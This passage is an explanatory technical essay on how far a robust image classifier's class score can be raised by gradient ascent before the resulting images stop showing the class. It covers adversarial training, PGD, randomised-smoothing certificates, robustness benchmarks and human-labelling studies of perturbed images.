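# How far a robust image classifier's score can be optimised before it misleads

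## Robust classifiers, their scores and the images that raise them

An image classifier, usually a neural network, takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "goldfinch" or "pineapple". One can keep the network fixed and alter a picture little by little to raise its score for a chosen class. With an ordinary classifier, the score rises sharply while the picture looks almost the same. With an adversarially robust classifier, whose training included pictures with small changes designed to mislead it, raising the score for "goldfinch" usually makes the picture look more like a goldfinch. It is much less clear how far this can go before a high score stops meaning what it meant on photographs.

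Most experiments on this question use a few standard image datasets. MNIST has greyscale images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 has small colour images in ten classes, and ImageNet has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broader ones, such as dog, bird and crab.

### Pictures as points

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Treating these numbers as coordinates makes the picture a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, called pixel space, and changing the picture moves the point. Photographs fill very little of this space, so a point picked at random looks like television static.

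A norm measures how far the point has moved. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each number. If one value changes by 0.3, another by 0.4 and the rest stay the same, the l2 distance is 0.5. The l-infinity norm is the largest single change, which here is 0.4. The two norms can differ greatly when a small change is spread over many values. Adding 0.01 to every value of a 224 by 224 picture brightens it so slightly that few people would notice. This change has an l-infinity size of 0.01, but its l2 size is about 3.9. For scale, an all-black picture lies about 388 from an all-white one in l2, and the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures is about 130, according to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong.

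### Logits, softmax and the climb

The last layer of the network puts out one raw number per class, the logit, which can take any value, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits z₁, …, zₖ into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. A class's probability can therefore rise just because the other classes' logits fall. Probability also cannot exceed 100%, whereas a logit can keep rising. With two classes, a lead of 9.2 in the logits already gives a probability of 99.99%.

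The score can be either a class's logit or its probability, and the choice affects the images. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) got visually better results by maximising the logit than by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability.

Gradient ascent raises the score by changing the image in small steps. The gradient of the score with respect to the pixels gives, for each of the 150,528 values, how fast the score would change if that value rose slightly. Gradient ascent moves the image a small step in the direction of the gradient, recomputes the gradient there, and repeats. Training a network also uses gradients, but it keeps the images fixed and changes the network's parameters to lower the loss.

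### Adversarial training

Gradients with respect to the pixels first drew attention as a way to attack classifiers. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 92.2% of test pictures correctly, but only 0.08% when an attacker could shift each colour value by up to 4 levels out of 255. A picture altered in this way, so that the network misclassifies it but people see nothing wrong, is called an adversarial example.

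The standard remedy is to train on such pictures. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the aim as a problem with one optimisation nested inside another:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and L the loss. The perturbation δ is a change to the picture, and the training radius ε caps its size in a chosen norm. The inner part finds the change within the radius that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the parameters to minimise this worst-case loss, averaged over the data. Ordinary training has the same form with δ fixed at zero.

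No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it by projected gradient descent (PGD), which for an l-infinity radius goes as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the radius around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every value by a fixed step, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
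4. Project: set any value that has strayed outside the radius back to the nearest value allowed.
5. Return to the second step, and stop after a set number of rounds.

Training on CIFAR-10 used a radius of 8 levels out of 255 and seven steps of 2 levels each, so an original value of 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. With an l2 radius, projection shrinks the whole displacement instead. If the picture has moved 0.8 and the radius is 0.5, projection multiplies every change by 0.625. After the last step, training updates the parameters on the perturbed picture and moves to the next batch.

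The name includes "descent" because the procedure increases the loss by descending its negative. If a class score replaces the loss, the same procedure raises that score on an already trained network.

### The training radius and the search budget

The search budget is the largest distance from the starting picture that the optimiser may cover when it raises a trained classifier's score. It does not have to stay within the training radius, and experimenters have set it far higher. Tsipras and colleagues did so to get changes large enough to see. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, did so to generate and edit pictures.

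| Experiment | Training radius (l2) | Search budget (l2) | Budget ÷ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues, MNIST | 1.5 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Tsipras and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 15 |
| Tsipras and colleagues, Restricted ImageNet | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Santurkar and colleagues, ImageNet | 3 | 40 | 13 |
| Santurkar and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 30 | 60 |
| Santurkar and colleagues, Restricted ImageNet | 3.5 | 300 | 86 |

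An l2 change of 3, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 picture, shifts each pixel value by about 2 levels out of 255, and a change of 40 shifts each by about 26. A budget of 300 is more than twice the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, so it hardly restricts the search.

Tsipras and colleagues note that training at the larger distance, the one used in their searches, would be impossible because perturbations of that size can change what a picture shows, and so its correct label. Mądry and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an adversary who can change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then recover the label.

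Santurkar and colleagues chose their training radii largely by convention, without considering how far the score could be optimised before it misleads. They took the common benchmark value of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, scaled it up roughly for larger images, and did not search for better values. A CIFAR-10 network trained at 1.0 gave almost exactly the same results.

### What happens when the score goes up

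This line of work began when Tsipras and colleagues compared ordinary and robust networks under the same large perturbation budget. They started from test pictures and used PGD to increase the loss, which lowers the probability of the correct class and lets another class take over. An ordinary network needs only an imperceptible change for this, and even with the large budget its pictures looked like noisy copies of the originals. The robust networks' pictures took on visible features of another class, and people could often take them for members of it. Before the pictures were changed, the ordinary network's gradients already looked like meaningless speckle, while the robust network's followed edges and other features a person would pick out. The team called these experiments exploratory, and the evidence at that stage consisted of pictures, with no count of what observers reported.

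Santurkar and colleagues then altered images to raise the scores of chosen classes and found that the images came to resemble those classes. Kaur and colleagues gave this phenomenon its usual name, perceptually-aligned gradients. They also found it in networks made robust by a different method, randomised smoothing, which averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the image.

The term has since taken on several meanings. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, point out that some researchers use it for gradients that highlight the relevant parts of a picture, and others for the ability to produce pictures by following the gradient. They use it for both, and for the sharpness of certain noise-averaged gradient maps. The sense that matters for optimising a score is Kaur's, in which changes that raise the score also make the picture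 look more like the class to people. Even if a gradient looks sensible at the starting photograph, this alignment may not hold as the score rises.

### The score as a proxy

The optimiser raises the classifier's score, but its user wants a picture that people accept. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity optimised in place of the real target, and proxies have a reputation for becoming unreliable when optimised hard. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark, and Marilyn Strathern popularised it as what is now called Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

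Taken literally, that is too strong. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) distinguishes three cases. It writes the proxy as M = G + ξ, the goal plus a discrepancy, and represents hard optimisation by keeping only samples in which M exceeds an ever higher threshold. Suppose the goal and discrepancy follow independent bell curves with variances of 3 and 1. Then about three quarters of a very high proxy value comes from the goal, and the goal keeps growing as the threshold rises. The paper calls this case benign, although the correlation between proxy and goal among the remaining samples approaches zero. In the weak case, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, however high the proxy goes. In the strong case, the goal falls to its minimum. The paper's example of the strong case has a heavy-tailed discrepancy, whose extreme values are far more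 common than under a bell curve, and large discrepancies occur with small values of the goal. In practice, nobody observes G or ξ separately, so which case applies is seldom known in advance.

A classifier's score seems most exposed to what *Embedded Agency* (2019), following Manheim and Garrabrant, calls extremal Goodhart, where optimisation leaves the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. The score was reliable on photographs, but gradient ascent moves away from photographs. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* warns more generally that a function that is almost always right on natural inputs is not necessarily safe to guide an enormous search. One advantage of testing this with images is that a person can check the goal by looking.

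### Three ways for score and picture to part

A classifier can give a high score to a class that is absent from the image. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced static that an ordinary ImageNet network labelled as a lion with near certainty. They made some of their pictures by evolutionary search and others by gradient ascent on the pixels, starting from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise and stopping at 99.99% probability. The results were mostly unrecognisable. They called such pictures fooling images, and the term can be extended to any image that a classifier confidently assigns to a class people do not see in it. In this broader sense, a photograph of a goldfinch with an invisible perturbation that makes the network label it a pineapple is also a fooling image.

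An unrealistic image is a milder failure, because people still recognise the class even though they would not mistake the picture for a real example of it. When Kaur and colleagues raised the score for "solar dish" on a smoothed network, they got an image of several solar dishes overlapping one another. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the goal, since it is far easier to produce an image people can recognise than one they would believe is real.

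In a label change, the perturbation is so large that people would also give the picture a different label, or could no longer decide on one. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple by a change of l2 size 19, less than half the budget of 40 in the table above. The correct label is then "pineapple", but an experimenter who still scores the classifier against "goldfinch" will record that label as an error. The classifier is actually wrong if it still labels the picture "goldfinch" with a high score.

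People may see a different digit in an altered image even when the change is within the radius used to train a classifier. Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits and asked people to label the results, counting a success when more than 70% agreed on a new digit. At an l-infinity distance of 0.3, the radius at which Mądry and colleagues had trained their MNIST network, an automated method succeeded for 21% of the digits. At 0.4, it succeeded for 37%, and changes made by hand succeeded for 88%. Distance alone doesn't determine what people see. A random perturbation of size 19, as large as the one that put a pineapple in the photograph, leaves the goldfinch clearly visible.

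## What adversarial training secures inside its radius

Suppose a robust classifier correctly labels a photograph "goldfinch". If training has worked for this photograph, the classifier gives the same label to every picture within the training radius of it. With x the photograph, y its correct label and f(x) the class with the highest score, the condition is:

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

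This condition fixes the label but not the score. The probability of "goldfinch" could fall from 95% to 40% within the radius, and the condition would still hold as long as no other class reached 40%. Adversarial training discourages such a fall, because the loss grows as the correct class's probability drops, but it sets no limit. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses a loss called TRADES, which also penalises differences between the network's outputs for the original and the perturbed picture, but this too only makes large changes in the score less likely.

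The condition holds for some photographs and fails for others. Nobody can check it directly, because the ball (the set of all pictures within the radius) contains too many pictures. Researchers instead attack each test picture and count it as robust if the attack fails. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that a failed attack does not rule out a successful one, and that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the share of pictures for which the condition holds, and a better attack can lower it.

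Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report that one ImageNet network classified 46.5% of 1,000 pictures correctly under 100 steps of PGD, but only 42.2% at the same radius under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that has become the standard test. For the most robust of their four networks, the figures were closer, at 63.9% and 62.3%.

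### Certified radii

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given distance changes the label, whatever method an attacker uses. Such proofs are hard to obtain for large networks, so Cohen and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which builds a new classifier g from an existing classifier f. To classify an image, g makes many copies of it, adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, uses f to label the copies, and returns the most frequent label.

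Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most frequent label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g's label stays the same within an l2 distance of

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.326, because a standard normal variable falls below 2.326 99% of the time, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.326. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

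The argument is easiest to follow with two classes. Moving the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. All we know about f is that it gives the top label to 99% of the original cloud, so we have to assume that its errors lie wherever they do most harm to the moved one. The most harmful arrangement turns out to be a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with all the errors on the far side. Even then, the top label keeps a share of

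Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

of the moved cloud. In the example, this share is at least 91% at a distance of 0.5 and 63% at a distance of 1. It reaches one half at 1.16, where the label can change. The proof needs no assumption about how f works inside. Without further knowledge of f, no larger radius is possible either, since for every longer δ there is some f with the same probabilities whose smoothed label does change.

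Randomised smoothing therefore limits the score as well as the label, if the score is defined as the share of noisy copies that f assigns to a class. According to a later result that Cohen and colleagues cite, Φ⁻¹ of this score can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, anywhere in pixel space. With σ = 0.5, an optimiser has to move a picture by at least 2.33 to raise a class from 1% to 99%. Ordinary adversarial training provides no such limit. But smoothing only limits how fast the score rises, so a picture that has moved far enough can still reach 99% without showing the class.

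In practice, the certified radius also depends on the number of noisy copies sampled. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling and used a lower confidence bound instead. If all n copies get the same label, this bound is α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. With the 100,000 copies and α of 0.001 they used, the bound is at most about 0.99993, which limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. This limit applies even to a classifier that gives every picture the same label, whose true radius is infinite. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to about 4.35σ. More noise also raises the limit, but it makes the pictures harder to classify.

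On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers were correct and certified for 49% of test pictures at an l2 radius of 0.5, for 37% at 1 and for 12% at 3. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 67% to 44% over the same range, because the larger radii needed more noise. These distances are small. A change of 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 picture, shifts each value by about a third of one level out of 255. Certification is also slow. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) notes that adversarially trained networks often do better against actual attacks, although their robustness is not proven.

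### How often the label holds

RobustBench, the usual record of progress, is a public leaderboard that ranks robust classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It uses an l-infinity radius of 8 levels out of 255 for CIFAR-10 and 4 levels for ImageNet, and has a separate CIFAR-10 ranking for an l2 radius of 0.5. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues raised the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack at 8/255 from about 71% to 73.71%. Bunzel (2026) found in *VanillaBench* that versions of MeanSparse, which modifies a network after training, led all three rankings. Those versions date from 2024, as does the newest model on the leaderboard.

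| Network | Dataset and radius | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse (2024), listed by Bunzel | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| Huang and colleagues (2026) | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 95.22% | 71.77% |
| MeanSparse (2024), listed by Bunzel | CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
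| MeanSparse (2024), listed by Bunzel | ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| Huang and colleagues (2026) | ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 76.03% | 56.07% |

The best CIFAR-10 network in the table fails on about a quarter of the test pictures at 8/255. On ImageNet, the best one fails on 38%, but it gets more than half of these wrong even without an attack. The 2026 networks of Huang and colleagues score lower than the leaders but are also much smaller.

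Two further results are hard to place in the table. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports that a very large network, adversarially trained on a web-scale collection of images, beat the earlier ImageNet l-infinity record by 11.4 points, which puts it above the leaderboard's best. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a classifier that uses random numbers when it makes a prediction and had no adversarial training. The test was a variant of AutoAttack adapted to randomised classifiers, so the figure isn't directly comparable with 75.28%. RobustBench does not admit such classifiers, because attacks tailored to them have often broken them.

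Robust classifiers are still less accurate than non-robust ones on unaltered images. The best non-robust classifiers in Bunzel's comparison reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet. Part of their lead comes from differences in network design, but non-robust networks of the same or a similar design still beat the l-infinity robust ones by 7.6 points on average on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

### Why robust accuracy may level off near 90%

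CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and it is odd that robust accuracy on it should have stuck at around 75%. To find out whether larger networks and more data would help, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures. They then fitted a formula of this kind to the results:

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

L is the loss on test pictures and combines performance with and without an attack. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and leave E, the loss that scale cannot remove.

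If the synthetic pictures were statistically indistinguishable from real ones, E would be about 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90% on a straight line fitted to the networks' losses and accuracies. With pictures from one of the team's best generators, E is about 0.56, and the same conversion gives about 84%. These accuracies are for a PGD attack and are about a point higher than under AutoAttack. The team estimated that, even with unlimited data, getting near the ceiling would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs. The ceiling is a long extrapolation, since no network in the study exceeded 74% under AutoAttack.

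The team then tested whether people would do better on the same pictures. AutoAttack had made their best network misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research group and the language model GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions, choosing one of the ten classes for each and marking their confidence as low or high. The three people later labelled the unaltered versions as well.

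On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly. Assuming they would also have been right on the other 7,371, which the network classified correctly, their accuracy over the whole test set is 90.46%, close to the ceiling from the scaling law. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute this to some perturbations within the permitted radius removing the original class from the picture. They counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, typically because the picture now clearly showed another class. The rest no longer showed any class clearly. Excluding all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the people's average to 96.46%.

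The match between the two 90% figures is weak evidence. The panel was only three colleagues, and the human figure depends on which network AutoAttack was fooling. The people were also about 25 points more accurate on the unaltered versions, so they got roughly one in ten of those wrong too. Some of the missing 10% therefore comes from tiny, blurry pictures that are hard to label even before an attack. The invalid pictures are better evidence, because they show that a change of 8 levels out of 255, which researchers usually treat as harmless, can sometimes change the label.

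### Labels that hold too well

In 39% of the invalid pictures, most people made the same mistake as the network. The network had responded to a change that people also saw, but the benchmark counted its answer as an error. A network could avoid this error only by keeping the old label after the true label had changed, a fault that Tramèr and colleagues call excessive invariance.

Adversarial training can fail whether its radius is small or large because of the way norms measure distance. Suppose the nearest picture of a different class lies at distance d from a photograph. Some harmless changes to the photograph, such as random noise, can be larger than d. If the training radius is smaller than d, the classifier may still mislabel the photograph after one of these changes. If the radius is larger than d, it includes the picture of the other class, and the robust classifier mislabels that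 picture because it gives everything within the radius the same label. A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but it would have to place every picture of the same class nearer than any picture of another class. Finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification problem, because one could then classify perfectly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

The digit experiment tested this on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, an automated method found the closest training digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and changed the original towards it within an l-infinity limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. They often agreed on a new label for the altered ones, especially those altered by hand at a limit of 0.4.

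The researchers then compared the classifiers' answers with the new human labels on only the digits whose label had changed. At a limit of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33% of these digits, while the network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained at that radius agreed with people on none of them.

Another classifier had the same fault despite a proof that, for at least 87% of test digits, it keeps the original, correct label under any change of up to 0.4. On all 100 automatically generated examples at that limit, including those whose label had not changed, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it covers only whether the classifier keeps the original label, which is no longer right for many of these digits.

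Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at radii from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained at larger radii agreed with people less often on the altered digits, and even those trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary network. Resistance to attack fades quickly beyond the training radius, but insensitivity to the alterations persisted beyond it. A network trained at 0.2 agreed with people less often than an ordinary one on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

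Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal this. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and the dataset may contain nothing like the altered digits, so a classifier can rely on crude cues that happen to work within it. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and survives changes of 0.4, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Shifting and rotating the digits during adversarial training made networks agree with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

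It is harder to know how far this applies to photographs. An l-infinity distance of 0.3 is about 76 levels out of 255, nearly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 radius. The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues can't settle the question, because excessive invariance would show up among the 7,371 pictures where the attack didn't change the network's label. Nobody labelled those pictures, and the 90.46% figure assumes that people would have agreed with the network on all of them.

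Reznik and colleagues compared people with robust ImageNet classifiers more directly, using pictures that were not limited to a small ball around a photograph. They took four networks trained at 4/255 and used an image generator to search for pictures that two of the networks would confidently assign to different classes. Sixty people chose between the two classes for 1,008 such pictures. The four networks matched individual choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched them about 86% of the time. The networks' figures are low partly because the two networks in each pair always disagree, so exactly one of them can match any given choice.

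Seventeen other robust networks offer a fairer comparison because they had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% agreement among people. All 17 were among the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet networks on RobustBench, so they were about as stable around photographs as any on the leaderboard, but their boundaries between classes still differed from people's.

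## Adversarial examples beyond the training radius

A robust accuracy figure applies to one perturbation size, usually the training radius, but an optimiser may move a picture much further. Researchers therefore measure accuracy at several larger sizes and plot a curve. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed replacing single figures with such curves, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that they should be the main tool for evaluating robustness.

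### Reading a robustness curve

For each test picture there is a smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong, and its size is zero if the classifier already gets the unaltered picture wrong. The curve's height at ε is the share of pictures whose smallest perturbation is larger than ε. The curve therefore starts at the accuracy without attack and never rises as ε grows. Like any robust accuracy figure, each point on a measured curve is an upper bound on the true value.

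Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues at MadryLab published such figures with their software library *Robustness* (2019). The table gives them for three CIFAR-10 networks of the same design under 100 steps of PGD. The second column shows how far each colour value would shift if the perturbation were spread evenly over the image.

| l2 size | Even shift (levels of 255) | Ordinary network | Trained at 0.5 | Trained at 1 |
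|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95.25% | 90.83% | 81.62% |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 7.34% | 82.31% | 75.53% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.14% | 70.11% | 68.61% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 0.00% | 40.22% | 52.61% |
| 2 | 9.2 | 0.00% | 4.97% | 18.05% |

The network trained at radius 0.5 loses accuracy gradually beyond that radius. Its accuracy falls by 21 percentage points between 0 and 0.5, by another 30 between 0.5 and 1, and by 35 between 1 and 2. At twice the training radius it still classifies 40% of the pictures correctly, while the ordinary network classifies none correctly. At four times the training radius, little of this protection remains.

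The curves of the two robust networks cross, with the one trained at 0.5 ahead by 1.5 points at 0.5 and behind by 12 points at 1. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows that, for any two sets of perturbation sizes that do not overlap, one can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier is better at every size in the first set and the other is better at every size in the second. A ranking at the benchmark radius may therefore not hold at larger sizes.

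A fall in the curve counts against the classifier only if people would still give the picture its old label. MadryLab's figures include no human labels, so the size of the changes is the only guide. At 0.25 and 0.5, a change spread evenly across the picture shifts each pixel value by one or two levels. This is unlikely to alter what people see, so nearly all the errors are the classifier's own. At 1, the shift is about 5 levels, and the same probably holds for most pictures. At 2, it is about 9 levels, slightly more than the 8 at which Bartoldson and colleagues found that some pictures no longer showed their original class. Some of the network's errors at 2 may therefore be correct responses to a changed label. The comparison is rough, because an l2 attack can concentrate its change in one part of the picture. The test marks every answer against the old label, so even a classifier that always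 agreed with people would have a falling curve.

Santurkar and colleagues' search budget of 30 on CIFAR-10 is 15 times the largest size in the table. At that distance, the classifier will almost certainly stop predicting the original label, but robust accuracy does not measure whether the image now contains the class whose score increased.

Accuracy falls similarly in the l-infinity norm. A MadryLab network trained at 8 levels out of 255 classifies 87.03% of unaltered pictures correctly, 53.29% at 8/255 and 17.62% at 16/255. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, treat changes of 8/255 to CIFAR-10 pictures as imperceptible. They report that at 16/255 some pictures look unchanged and others partly resemble another class, and that at 32/255 many have a new label. This description rests on example pictures, not on a count of human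 answers, and the invalid pictures of Bartoldson and colleagues are exceptions to it. Contrast also seems to matter, since low-contrast pictures in the examples change label at sizes that leave high-contrast ones recognisable.

### Training for aligned gradients

Adversarial training is not the only way to get a curve that falls slowly. Since robust networks have perceptually aligned gradients, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks directly for aligned gradients, without any perturbed pictures, and tested whether they became robust. Their loss was

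cross-entropy + λ × Σ over classes (1 − cos(gᵧ, rᵧ))

Here gᵧ is the gradient of the logit for class y with respect to the pixels, and rᵧ is a reference gradient that ought to make the picture look more like y. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way, and λ sets the weight of this term. Nobody has true reference gradients, so the team's best version took them from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns which way to change a noisy picture to make it more probable. By Bayes' rule,

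∇ log p(y|x) = ∇ log p(x|y) − ∇ log p(x)

The right-hand side is the direction towards pictures of class y minus the direction towards pictures in general, which leaves the part specific to y.

The team compared this network with adversarially trained ones of the same design (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack:

| Training | No attack | l2 0.5 | l2 1.0 | l-infinity 8/255 | l-infinity 16/255 |
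|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, l2 0.5 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 18.81% | 19.63% | 0.50% |
| Adversarial, l-infinity 8/255 | 82.49% | 56.57% | 25.26% | 37.59% | 8.02% |
| Aligned gradients | 78.56% | 55.39% | 30.43% | 23.97% | 1.92% |

The network adversarially trained in l2 is 8 points more accurate than the aligned-gradient network on unaltered pictures and 5.4 points more accurate under perturbations of l2 size 0.5, but 11.6 points less accurate at size 1.0. Ganz and colleagues found this surprising because their loss constrains gradients only at the training pictures, whereas adversarial training works on the region around them. In further runs, a larger λ made networks more robust and their gradients, judged by eye, better aligned.

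But the adversarially trained network in this comparison was weak. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, adversarially trained a ResNet-18 at the same l2 radius and measured accuracies of 88.49% without attack and, also under AutoAttack, 66.65% at 0.5 and 34.72% at 1.0. All three are higher than the aligned-gradient network's. Ganz and colleagues also acknowledge that adversarial training at 1.0 would give a network that is more robust at that size but much less accurate on unaltered pictures. Their experiment is good evidence that training for aligned gradients makes a network robust, but poor evidence that this robustness extends further than that of adversarial training.

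### Other norms, bending and recolouring

A perturbation can also fall outside the training ball while looking small to people. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Shifting each by 8 levels stays within an l-infinity radius of 8/255, but the l2 size of the change is 1.74, more than three times an l2 radius of 0.5. Changing a single value by 127 levels stays within that l2 radius but is about 16 times the l-infinity radius.

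Pixel norms are an even worse measure of recolouring and bending. Slightly recolouring a whole picture produces a large l2 distance. Bending a picture moves its edges, and moving a sharp edge by one pixel can turn a pixel beside it from black to white. That is the largest possible l-infinity change, though people may hardly notice it.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built an ImageNet benchmark of attacks that were not used to train the classifiers, including simulated fog and snow. The defences available at the time gave little protection. Dai and colleagues later formally defined an unforeseen attack as one that allows every perturbation allowed in training, plus others. Examples include an attack with a larger radius in the same norm and one that keeps the training radius but also allows the image to be bent.

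The table shows their results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The last four columns each add the named kind of perturbation to those used in training, and the final column combines all of them, including recolouring.

| Training | No attack | Training ball | l2 1 | l-infinity 12/255 | Bending | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 0.5 | 88.49% | 66.65% | 34.72% | 6.44% | 0.76% | 0.33% |
| l2 0.5, variation penalty | 85.21% | 67.38% | 40.74% | 13.43% | 34.40% | 11.77% |
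| l-infinity 8/255 | 82.83% | 47.47% | 24.94% | 28.09% | 4.38% | 2.48% |
| l-infinity 8/255, variation penalty | 72.91% | 48.84% | 24.38% | 33.69% | 18.62% | 12.59% |

Bending lowers the l2 network's accuracy from 67% to below 1%. Recolouring alone lowers it by only 0.13 points, so unforeseen changes are not always damaging.

The variation penalty comes from a theorem about how much worse the loss can get outside the training ball. Let h(x) be the logits for picture x. The variation over a set of perturbations is the largest distance between the logits of any two pictures in the set, averaged over the data:

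V = E [ max over x₁, x₂ of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ]

Dai and colleagues proved that the loss on a larger set of perturbations exceeds the loss on the training perturbations by at most a constant times V, the variation in the logits, over the larger set. The larger set is unknown during training, so their penalty reduces V inside the training ball. This helps only if lower variation inside the ball comes with lower variation outside it. They proved such a link for linear models and measured it in neural networks. Across 315 saved versions of networks trained at 8/255, variation at 16/255 stayed below a modest fixed multiple of variation at 8/255. Limiting variation inside the radius thus seems to limit it outside as well, at least up to twice the radius. But they warn that the bound can be loose, and on the l-infinity networks the penalty lowered accuracy without attack by up to 10 points and brought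 no gain against l2 attacks of radius 1.

### Perceptual adversarial training

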